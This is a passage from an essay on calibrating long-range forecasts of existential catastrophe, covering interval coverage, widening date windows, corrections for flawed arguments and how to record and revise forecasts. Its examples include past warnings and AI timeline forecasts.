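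We can turn the 14% into a rough estimate for our window, because 25 to 75 years is 50 years plus or minus 50%. If errors follow a lognormal curve centred on the forecast, and 14% of forecasts were off by no more than 30% of the horizon, then about 24% would be off by no more than 50%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of those technologies may never have arrived, whereas a conditional window assumes the event happens. But Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than 20 years, which may well have done worse.

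More seriously for our purposes, Kott and Perconti's study did not count technologies that nobody predicted, and it left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A forecaster could therefore score perfectly on such a test and still fail to predict an invention that destroys humanity.

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that past forecasting exercises teach us little about how accurate long-range forecasts are. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and many of their claims were too vague to check, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. They rarely had much incentive to be accurate, and there was rarely a simple forecasting method to compare their results with.

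Muehlhauser commissioned a study of more than 400 long-range forecasts, but advised against drawing major conclusions from it as well. In one case, a forecaster in 1975 correctly described the antennas that space agencies would use in 1985. The study counted this as an error of 13 years because the antennas were already in place in 1972.

He also thinks people overstate how quickly accuracy falls. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points for events one or two years away, and by about 16 for longer forecasts, mostly of three to five years.

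### How often the truth falls inside the interval

To correct a window, we need to know its coverage, the share of such intervals that contain the true value. An 80% interval should have 80% coverage. We can't get this figure from the records above, because the forecasters gave single dates or probabilities instead of ranges, and the nearest measurements span ten years at most.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked forecasts of energy costs against actual 2019 costs. The experts' 90% intervals were much less likely to contain the actual cost than the intervals from statistical models. Nearly all the forecasts underestimated progress. The researchers caution in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that they could compare only a few technologies,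 and that some experts' ranges did contain the actual cost.

Such intervals can fail quickly, as they did for wind power. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* compares costs in 2019–20 with a 2015 survey of experts. Within five years, costs had fallen below the low estimate, to which the experts had given a 10% chance.

Statistical models can be overconfident too. *Horizon-Aware Forecasting of Hypertension Prevalence and Mean Total Cholesterol in Chinese Men* tested models whose 80% intervals for the prevalence of high blood pressure contained the true value 55% of the time one year ahead, 44% at two years and 23% at five. The five-year figure is based on only 30 intervals and doesn't measure expert judgement, but it shows that coverage can fall as the horizon grows.

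It is better to build intervals from past forecast errors than to ask forecasters how confident they feel. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) did this for energy projections in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) applies the same approach to the costs of many technologies, assuming that they all follow the same kind of random process but with different trends and volatility. Errors across the whole group then show how wide the interval should be for any one technology.

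There are no past errors in forecasting existential catastrophes to learn from, so a forecaster can use this method only for parts of the forecast, such as when a technology will arrive. The errors can be large. For several decades, forecasts of what nuclear power would cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. The middle of our window, on a logarithmic scale, is 43 years from now. If a forecast of a catastrophe at that point were wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the catastrophe would happen in 14 or 130 years, both outside the window.

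### Widening the window

If we assume that 80% intervals for events this far away contain the actual date only 50% of the time, we can work out how much wider the window has to be. The 50% figure is a guess, but a reasonable one given the records of shorter-range forecasts.

On a normal curve, an 80% interval reaches 1.28 standard deviations either side of the median, while a 50% interval reaches 0.67. The interval therefore has to become 1.28/0.67, or 1.9, times as wide. We apply this on a logarithmic scale, because errors in long-range dates tend to grow with the distance. With a and b for the two ends of the window and k for the widening factor:

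> middle m = √(a × b), and ratio r = √(b/a)
>
> new window = m / r^k to m × r^k

The geometric mean of 25 and 75 years is 43.3 years, and each end of the window is a factor of 1.73 away from it. Raising 1.73 to the power 1.9 gives 2.84. Dividing and multiplying 43.3 by 2.84 gives a new window of about 15 to 123 years, or 2041 to 2149.

| True coverage of the 80% interval | Widening factor | Corrected window in years | Calendar dates |
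|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 | 25 to 75 | 2051 to 2101 |
| 70% | 1.2 | 22 to 85 | 2048 to 2111 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 19 to 100 | 2045 to 2126 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 15 to 123 | 2041 to 2149 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 11 to 166 | 2037 to 2192 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 5 to 395 | 2031 to 2421 |

On an ordinary scale, correcting for 40% coverage would make the window open 11 years ago.

At 50% coverage, the original window of 2051 to 2101 still holds half of the risk, with a quarter before it and a quarter after. A constant hazard over a century would also put half of the risk in that window. So if this coverage is right, the forecaster's work on causes has led to about the same share as having no opinion about timing.

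The correction widens the conditional window without changing the total risk, but it does change the risk in each period. If the total risk is 20%, the correction raises the chance of a catastrophe before 2051 from 2% to 5%. About 4% of the probability in the widened curve falls after 2200, so a forecaster whose forecast ends that year has to choose a later end date or rescale the rest of the curve.

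Widening the window corrects for errors that are as likely to be early as late. If the errors are mostly in one direction, the middle of the window has to move too. Someone who is forecasting mainly about AI and thinks, based on the tournament results, that their dates are a quarter too late would multiply both ends of the widened window by 0.75, which gives 11 to 92 years.

Another approach is to mix the forecast with a baseline. Suppose we give 60% weight to the original window and 40% to Gott's rule, counted from 1945 and cut off at the end of 2200. If both imply the same total risk, and the forecast puts 80% of it inside the window while the baseline puts 36% there, the mixture puts 62% inside the window, 20% before it and 18% after it. Mixing makes sense if the forecaster thinks the causal argument is either roughly right or worthless, but widening the window is better if they expect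 the argument to be somewhat wrong. Doing both would usually correct for the same mistakes twice.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Very low probabilities need a separate correction, which matters most for the claim that hardly anything can go wrong before 2051. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

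> P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of the report being flawed.

Mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a check that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Some mistakes are in the model rather than the arithmetic. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had ignored the reactions of one form of lithium. titotal gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican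 nomination at 2% by assuming he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. The stages were probably linked, so surviving one made the next much easier. A forecaster who multiplies the chances of several steps towards a catastrophe can make the same mistake.

Suppose a forecaster has an argument that the risk before 2051 is only 0.1%. They think there is a 20% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be 10%. The overall risk is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.1%. If the total risk is one in six, this is too high for an 80% interval that starts in 2051, which requires the risk before then to be no more than about 1.7%.

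The correction also lowers very high estimates. If a model implies a 99% chance of catastrophe by 2101, but there is a 30% chance that the model is wrong and the risk is only 10%, the overall estimate is 72%. The correction makes little difference when the model's estimate is already close to what the forecaster would believe without the model.

Ord and colleagues argue that independent arguments can reduce doubt, which answers the objection that doubt never ends because every argument, including this one, could be flawed. If two independent arguments for a late opening date each have a 20% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 4%. But arguments about AI often share an assumption, such as how fast research will go, and an error in that assumption undermines them all.

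### A record written by survivors

In one of their examples, physicists had argued that a new particle accelerator was safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005 that this argument ignored the survivors' bias that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues later modelled in a study of natural extinction. They repaired the argument with other evidence and estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. By then the accelerator had been running for five years with a flawed safety case.

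Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom later called this kind of gap in the record the "anthropic shadow", which arises because disasters that would have prevented our existence can't appear in our past. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the gap does not bias risk estimates in the way they claim.

The estimated risk of extinction depends on whether humanity's survival so far counts as evidence. Suppose the annual risk since 1945 has been either 1% or 0.01%, and we initially consider the two equally likely. Humanity had a 44% chance of surviving 81 years at the higher rate and a 99% chance at the lower one. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the higher rate now has a 31% probability, and the risk over the next 25 years is 7%. If survival is not evidence, because nobody could have observed anything else, the higher rate keeps its 50% probability and the risk is 11%.

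The case for counting our survival as evidence is that a dangerous world is less likely to contain anybody in 2026, so our being here is evidence for a safer one. That seems right when the question is whether one particular civilisation survives. But the dispute is about the size of the total risk, and it hardly affects a date window. In this example, the years from 2051 to 2101 hold about 48% of the next century's risk on either view.

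These forecasts would be hard to score even if people survived the catastrophe, because a single catastrophe gives us only one outcome. We would need at least ten independent intervals to tell 80% coverage from 50% with much confidence. Tetlock and colleagues similarly point out that after 25 years without a nuclear war, we can't tell whether the risk was 5% a year and the world was lucky, or whether the risk was a billion times smaller.

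The proliferation experts thought nuclear war less likely than the other forecasters did, and so earned better scores on it. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the other forecasters would have scored better. A good score on forecasts of a rare disaster may therefore show only that the disaster has not happened yet.

The choice of scoring rule can make this worse. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1%. One forecaster says 2% and another says 0.01%. Under the Brier score, their expected penalties for being wrong are almost identical, because both answers are about one percentage point away from the truth. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens:

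> logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Under this rule, the expected penalty for saying 0.01% is about twelve times as large as the penalty for saying 2%. If the catastrophe happens, the two forecasters' penalties are 9.2 and 3.9, and a forecast of zero would get an infinite penalty. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend logarithmic scoring for cataclysms. It can't help with extinction, because no one would be left to score the forecasts, but it can discourage people from neglecting smaller disasters.

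### Whether policy should use these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from an asteroid. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no similar past events or established theory to use. They have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a person judges such rare events well. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments must justify restricting what people do, and that an estimate nobody can test is a poor justification.

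titotal similarly thinks these estimates confuse more than they inform. One of the problems he describes is a false kind of humility. A person who knows nothing about volcanoes might think it modest to give the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a huge eruption within 50 years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Well-known estimates can also spread, as people who are unsure move towards a respected thinker's number and the agreement then looks like independent support.

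The tournament results support much of this criticism, since accuracy over three years did not help identify whose long-term estimates to trust. But discarding every estimate goes too far. Tetlock and colleagues argue that giving no weight to people with good records means being certain that their past success is irrelevant to predicting the future. A government that ignores the probabilities must still decide how much to spend on preventing pandemics or testing AI systems, and its budget will imply an unstated view of the risk.

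Forecasters can also make their estimates easier to test. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the worried and sceptical participants in its follow-up project to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about AI. Those answers could show whose account of AI is failing, though they won't show who is right about 2100. Ord and colleagues suggest that if a model of a catastrophe also predicts smaller, more frequent disasters, we can test it by comparing those predictions with what happens.

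Some decisions need very little precision. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of extinction from AI, and is worth adopting if it removes at least 0.1 percentage points of risk. Anyone who puts the risk at 0.2% or more should support it. That includes the tournament's superforecasters (0.38%) and its AI experts (3%), but not the sceptics in the follow-up (0.1%). If the measure had to remove one percentage point to be worth adopting, the superforecasters and the experts would disagree about it, and a government would need a better basis for its decision than either group's median.

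If a catastrophe is coming and preparing for it takes 20 years, the original window of 25 to 75 years implies a 4% chance that it arrives before preparations are finished. Widening the window to 15 to 123 years raises that chance to 17%. Neither figure is reliable enough to set a budget, but both are reasons to start preparing well before 2051.

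## Recording and revising the window as years pass

Most people who publish a window of 2051 to 2101 today will die before anyone can tell whether they were right. Until then, others can judge only how they revise the window, which requires a record of what they believed at the start.

### What to write down

The record should give cumulative probabilities for several calendar dates, because a range alone leaves out most of the distribution. It also needs a reason for each end of the window, signposts (events that would change the forecast) and a date for the next review. The table shows these entries for the invented forecast of a 12% total risk by the end of 2200.

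| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Humanity passes the point of no return to an existential catastrophe |
| Cumulative probability | 0.3% by the start of 2036, 1.8% by 2051, 9% by 2101, 12% by the end of 2200 |
| Reason for the earliest date | A moratorium on advanced AI holds until 2050, and scientists keep refusing to build mirror bacteria |
| Reason for the latest date | By 2100, governments can contain any engineered pathogen within days |
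| Signpost for an earlier window | A developer breaks the moratorium: raise the 2051 figure to 5% |
| Signpost for a later end | No worldwide system for detecting pathogens by 2080: raise the 2200 figure to 16% |
| Next review | January 2029, or within a month of any signpost |
| Doubtful cases | Three named judges decide within two years |

It is best to decide how much each result would change the forecast before the result is known, while the forecaster has nothing to explain away. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that AI able to take over the world will arrive before 2051. Their signpost is that AI does all of a leading company's research by the end of 2029. They think this has a 50% chance if such AI will arrive before 2051, and a 5% chance if it won't. The signpost's overall chance is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 32%. If it happens, the 60% should rise to 0.30/0.32, or 94%. If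 2029 ends without it, the 60% should fall to 0.30/0.68, or 44%.

The two new figures still average 60% when each is weighted by its probability. For any signpost, the weighted average of the possible new figures should equal the current figure, so a forecaster who expects the next review to raise the figure should raise it now.

### After ten quiet years

Suppose it is the start of 2036 and no existential catastrophe has happened. The forecaster removes the risk assigned to the past ten years and rescales what is left:

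> new total risk = (old total risk − risk in the years that passed) / (1 − risk in the years that passed)

If Ord's one in six is spread evenly over the century from 2026, about 1.8 percentage points fall in the first ten years. If no catastrophe has happened by 2036, the probability for the rest of the century is (16.7% − 1.8%)/(1 − 0.018), or 15.1%. It is lower only because 90 years remain instead of 100, and the hazard is still 0.18% a year.

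The earlier worked example, in which AI arrives on Ord's dates and has a 10% chance of immediately causing a catastrophe, needs more information, because a decade without a catastrophe could mean either that AI able to take over the world has not arrived or that it arrived without causing one. Every forecast in the table ends at the start of 2126, and shares are rounded.

| Forecast | Total risk | Share before 2051 | Share from 2051 to 2101 | Share after 2101 |
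|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, in 2026 | 16.7% | 27% | 50% | 23% |
| Constant hazard, in 2036 | 15.1% | 18% | 56% | 26% |
| Arrival model, in 2026 | 15.3% | 51% | 36% | 14% |
| Arrival model, in 2036, AI has not arrived | 14.3% | 35% | 48% | 16% |
| Arrival model, in 2036, AI arrived safely | 6.1% | 14% | 57% | 29% |

If AI has not arrived by 2036, its median arrival date moves from 2038 to late 2056. It was 12 years away and is now 21 years away. A date that recedes faster than time passes looks like an excuse, but here it follows from the long tail of Ord's distribution, because each year without AI is evidence for the slower scenarios. (A real forecaster in 2036 would also know how capable AI had become, which could easily matter more.)

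The same excuse doesn't work for a catastrophe that stays "25 to 75 years away". If we draw the original 80% interval as a lognormal curve, it puts only about 0.03% of the risk before 2036. The forecaster expected ten years without a catastrophe, so in 2036 the window should still be 2051 to 2101, which is then 15 to 65 years away. Even if nothing has happened by 2051, the 80% interval moves only to about 2056 to 2103. Someone who repeats "25 to 75 years" in 2036 has moved the window to 2061 to 2111 and needs a new reason for each end.

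A constant hazard could justify forecasting the same wait every year, but not an 80% interval of 25 to 75 years. With a constant hazard and no end date, the far end of an 80% interval is about 22 times as distant as the near end, whereas 75 years is only three times as distant as 25.

### Warnings that have had time to fail

Few past warnings have failed as plainly as von Foerster's predicted date for an infinite population. Others are too vague to check, apply only if some condition is met, or cover a period that has not ended.

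In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) warned that technology was outgrowing the Earth and its political systems, and that the resulting crisis would probably develop "far beyond all earlier patterns" by 1980. He used that date because *Fortune* had asked him and other prominent Americans to imagine the country 25 years later, according to The Free Press. He thought the globe was "dangerously small" for the explosive power people would have by 1980, but said it would be presumptuous to answer firmly whether war would come before then. Because he made no firm prediction about war, the absence of a nuclear war doesn't show that his warning was wrong, but it's also hard to give him much credit for it.

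The novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow made a much bolder forecast in 1960. He wrote in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* that if countries did not agree to stop nuclear tests and the arms race accelerated, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years, and some bombs would go off within ten. He called this a certainty. China tested a bomb in 1964, but no nuclear weapon has exploded through war, accident or madness since he wrote.

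The arms race continued after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop all tests except underground ones, so Snow's defenders would have a weak case for saying that his condition failed. He argued on statistical grounds that if enough states make enough bombs, some will eventually explode. That may be true, but it doesn't give a date without a yearly rate. To be 99% sure of an explosion within ten years, he needed a 37% chance of one each year. The experts whom Tetlock and colleagues questioned in 1997 put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat over the next ten years at only 5%.

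Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. So that his own date would not keep moving, Vinge added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

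Vinge's thirty-year forecast ran out in 2023, but his range stays open through 2030, and Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 falls inside it. He never said how surprised he would be by a date outside the range, so we couldn't score it precisely even in 2031. His record of revisions is still better than most. He said that computer hardware levelling off in the early 2000s would count against him. In notes from 2003, reprinted in Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013), he kept the same range instead of pushing it back ten years. He also decided that the best objection was about software, and suggested watching two trends, large software projects and the use of ideas from biology in massively parallel computers. Neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI systems, fit the second trend well.

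Vinge also quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. It didn't, but events with a probability just over 50% fail to happen nearly half the time, so one failure is weak evidence about Good's judgement.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made two dated claims that we can check separately. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he wrote that an intelligent robot seemed possible by 2030, and that the breakthrough needed for "assemblers", molecular machines able to build almost any product, was "quite likely" within 20 years. The first date is still open, but the second passed without such machines. That forecast failed, although "quite likely" allowed for some chance of this outcome.

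Joy explained why he had changed his mind. He had expected progress in computer chips to slow around 2010, but extended the trend by another 30 years after a physicist told him that electronics made from single molecules was now practical. Chips kept improving after 2010, but not because molecules replaced the transistor, so a forecaster who had recorded only the date would not have noticed that the reason for it was wrong. Joy gave no date for extinction and relied on other people's odds, including the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least 30%.

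### A bet that nobody can settle

In 2003 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave humanity about even odds of getting through this century. If that risk is spread evenly, it is about 0.7% a year, which leaves an 85% chance of 23 years without a catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe since 2003 is therefore only weak evidence against his estimate. Someone who initially gave equal credence to Rees's estimate and to the view that the risk is negligible should now give them about 46% and 54%, respectively.

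He also made a forecast with an early deadline, betting that in some six-month period beginning before 2021, one incident of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the bet in 2017, with $400 at stake for charity. Ostertag quotes the bet's careful terms in *All We Have Is Each Other*. They name the health agencies whose figures count, use the highest figure, exclude indirect deaths, and define "bioerror" as an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack.

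Then Covid-19 easily passed the casualty threshold, but a natural pandemic didn't count. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. Rees (2021) explains in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* that the two men agreed to wait because they couldn't rule out a laboratory leak, and that they thought the bet might never be settled. The argument continues more than five years later. Ashish Jha, the White House's former Covid coordinator, now thinks the source was probably a leak (Hall, 2026, *After years of debate, former COVID response coordinator acknowledges pandemic source*), which would make Rees the winner.

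The terms specified how to count the casualties but not who would decide the cause, or what to do if nobody could. An existential catastrophe could make this problem worse, since people might argue for decades about whether humanity had already passed a point of no return. Naming judges and a deadline in advance prevents forecasters from choosing whichever interpretation suits them, though it won't make the evidence clearer.

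These warnings are too few to give a success rate, and we remember them because famous people made them. Snow's prediction that bombs would explode and Rees's prediction of a million casualties can at least be tested fairly, because people would have survived to see either one come true.

### Convenient dates

Critics often say that forecasters choose dates to suit themselves. The best-known version of this criticism is the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people expect a hoped-for technology to arrive just before they would otherwise die. The writer Kevin Kelly named it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

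The evidence for this law is thin. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept the original data, and Kelly's own small search supports only the weaker claim that many people expect advanced AI within their lifetime. AI Impacts adds that the supposed motive, hope of escaping death, would apply much more to uploading a human mind to a computer than to human-level AI. It applies even less to an existential catastrophe, which offers no such escape.

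*AI timeline predictions*, a LessWrong post, describes a test of the supposed law that people predict human-level AI will arrive shortly before their own deaths. The test used 65 forecasts, assumed that everyone lives to 80, and checked whether each forecast date came before the forecaster's death. It included forecasts by people of unknown age only if the date was so late that the person would obviously be dead, which biases the sample against the law. It is also biased in the law's favor, because a 40-year-old who honestly expects AI in 20 years counts as a success. A better test would compare forecasters of different ages. If the law holds, 60-year-olds should give dates about 20 years away and 30-year-olds dates about 50 years away.

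Another alleged pattern is that forecasters always place AI about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 forecasts and found that dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common. They also reported that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, which would suggest that the experts had no special knowledge.

That second finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to an error in building and reading a spreadsheet. Sotala (2016) agreed in a blog post with the same title, and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. Grace's correction affects the comparison of experts with non-experts, but not the cluster at 15 to 25 years. AI Impacts (2015) found that people working on AGI gave substantially earlier dates than other AI researchers.

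It is harder to tell whether the dates recede. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of 0.13 between the date of a forecast and the number of years it gave. The correlation would have been negative if later forecasters had kept to the same calendar dates as earlier ones. The six forecasts from before 1980 were all shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But most of the forecasts were made within a decade or two, and by different people, so they can't show whether any one forecaster kept postponing a date.

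Forecasters have conflicting incentives. A near date attracts attention and makes a problem seem urgent. Pinker complained that people see pessimists as "serious and responsible" and optimists as complacent, which rewards high estimates of risk regardless of the date. But Ord warns in his Forethought essay that most people treat a named year as the moment they may start complaining that nothing has happened. A date 15 to 25 years away still matters to an audience but delays the complaints. It could just as well be an honest guess about a difficult project, so a cluster of forecasts in that range doesn't by itself prove anything about motives.

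A window of 25 to 75 years is even safer for the forecaster. A 50-year-old who expects to live to 80 will see only its first five years. On the lognormal curve used above, about 80% of the risk falls after that, so even a correct forecast would probably come true after the forecaster's death. This is a good reason to ask for signposts that can fail within a few years, though it doesn't make the window wrong.

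### AI dates that moved closer

Forecast dates for AGI have recently moved earlier. Ord's essay includes a graph by 80,000 Hours of the average forecast on Metaculus, which fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5 over a period of five years. If the expected date had stayed the same, the wait would have fallen only to 45 years, so the date moved about 40 years earlier.

Some of this was learning. Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, though *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* reports that they were still much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups had thought carefully about the subject, and AI still progressed faster than they expected, which is a sound reason to expect AI sooner.

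A bet is a cleaner example because its test is fixed in advance. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* quotes an offer by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who expected slow progress. They bet at even odds that no more than one of several milestones would happen before 2026. The milestones included a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a score above 90% on MATH, and a training run using hardware worth $1 billion. Before the deadline, one of the two wrote on Manifold that they would very probably lose. He said his dates had simply been too late, and he had not noticed that past trends already pointed to a loss.

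Forecasters can also revise their estimates to match the general mood. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a reader found it a little suspicious that a forecaster's estimates had gradually moved in the same direction as the mood. The reader also noted that these revisions came before the release of ChatGPT, when the mood changed most. Timing is a useful clue because a forecaster who revises before the mood changes is unlikely to be following it.

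The revisions around *AI 2027* moved dates both earlier and later. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 a few years earlier, according to Ord, but by the time the scenario was written he considered that year an early possibility. Many news outlets still reported it as a firm prediction. By January 2026 his median had moved to the end of 2030, but his group moved its dates earlier again after METR's findings about Anthropic. Erdil, who expects slower progress, has moved his dates earlier since 2023, while Kokotajlo's forecast for the automation of remote work has moved later. These opposite moves are modest evidence of learning, because we would expect both men to move in the same direction if they had only been following the mood.

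These changes of two or three years have been well publicised, and Ord expects some people to treat an uneventful 2027 as discrediting the whole field. That would be a mistake, since Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025.

### Telling learning from drift

A forecast can change for four reasons: time has passed, new evidence has arrived, the forecaster has found a mistake, or the definition has changed. Separating these reasons helps distinguish learning from drift. The effect of passing time follows from arithmetic. Changes due to new evidence or a mistake count as learning, provided the forecaster can name the evidence or the mistake. A new definition calls for a new forecast, which the forecaster should record beside the old one. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, replacing "tasks" with "occupations" moved the median by 69 years because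 the question had changed, not because anyone had learned something new.

Reviewers should then look at the probability of the event by a fixed calendar date, because medians can mislead them by moving predictably even when the forecaster does everything right. Ord's dates imply a 67% chance that AI arrives before 2051. There is a 43% chance that it arrives before 2036, which would raise that figure to 100%, and a 57% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 42%. Weighted by probability, the average is still 67%, although the median moves 18 years later if AI doesn't arrive before 2036.

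If a forecaster's probability for a fixed date moves the same way at every review, and other people can predict the next move, the forecaster is reacting too slowly. This probably explains part of Metaculus's 40-year shift, since a single surprise can't easily explain a fall that large in five years. One or two moves in the same direction are weak evidence of the problem, and even four in a row would happen one time in eight if each move were equally likely to go either way.

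The most suspicious pattern is a window that moves later at every review while the recorded reasons stay the same. A forecaster can justify moving the opening date from 2051 to 2061 by citing a signpost, such as a moratorium that has held for longer than expected. If the only reason is that nothing has happened yet, the date should stay at 2051, because the original forecast already predicted that.
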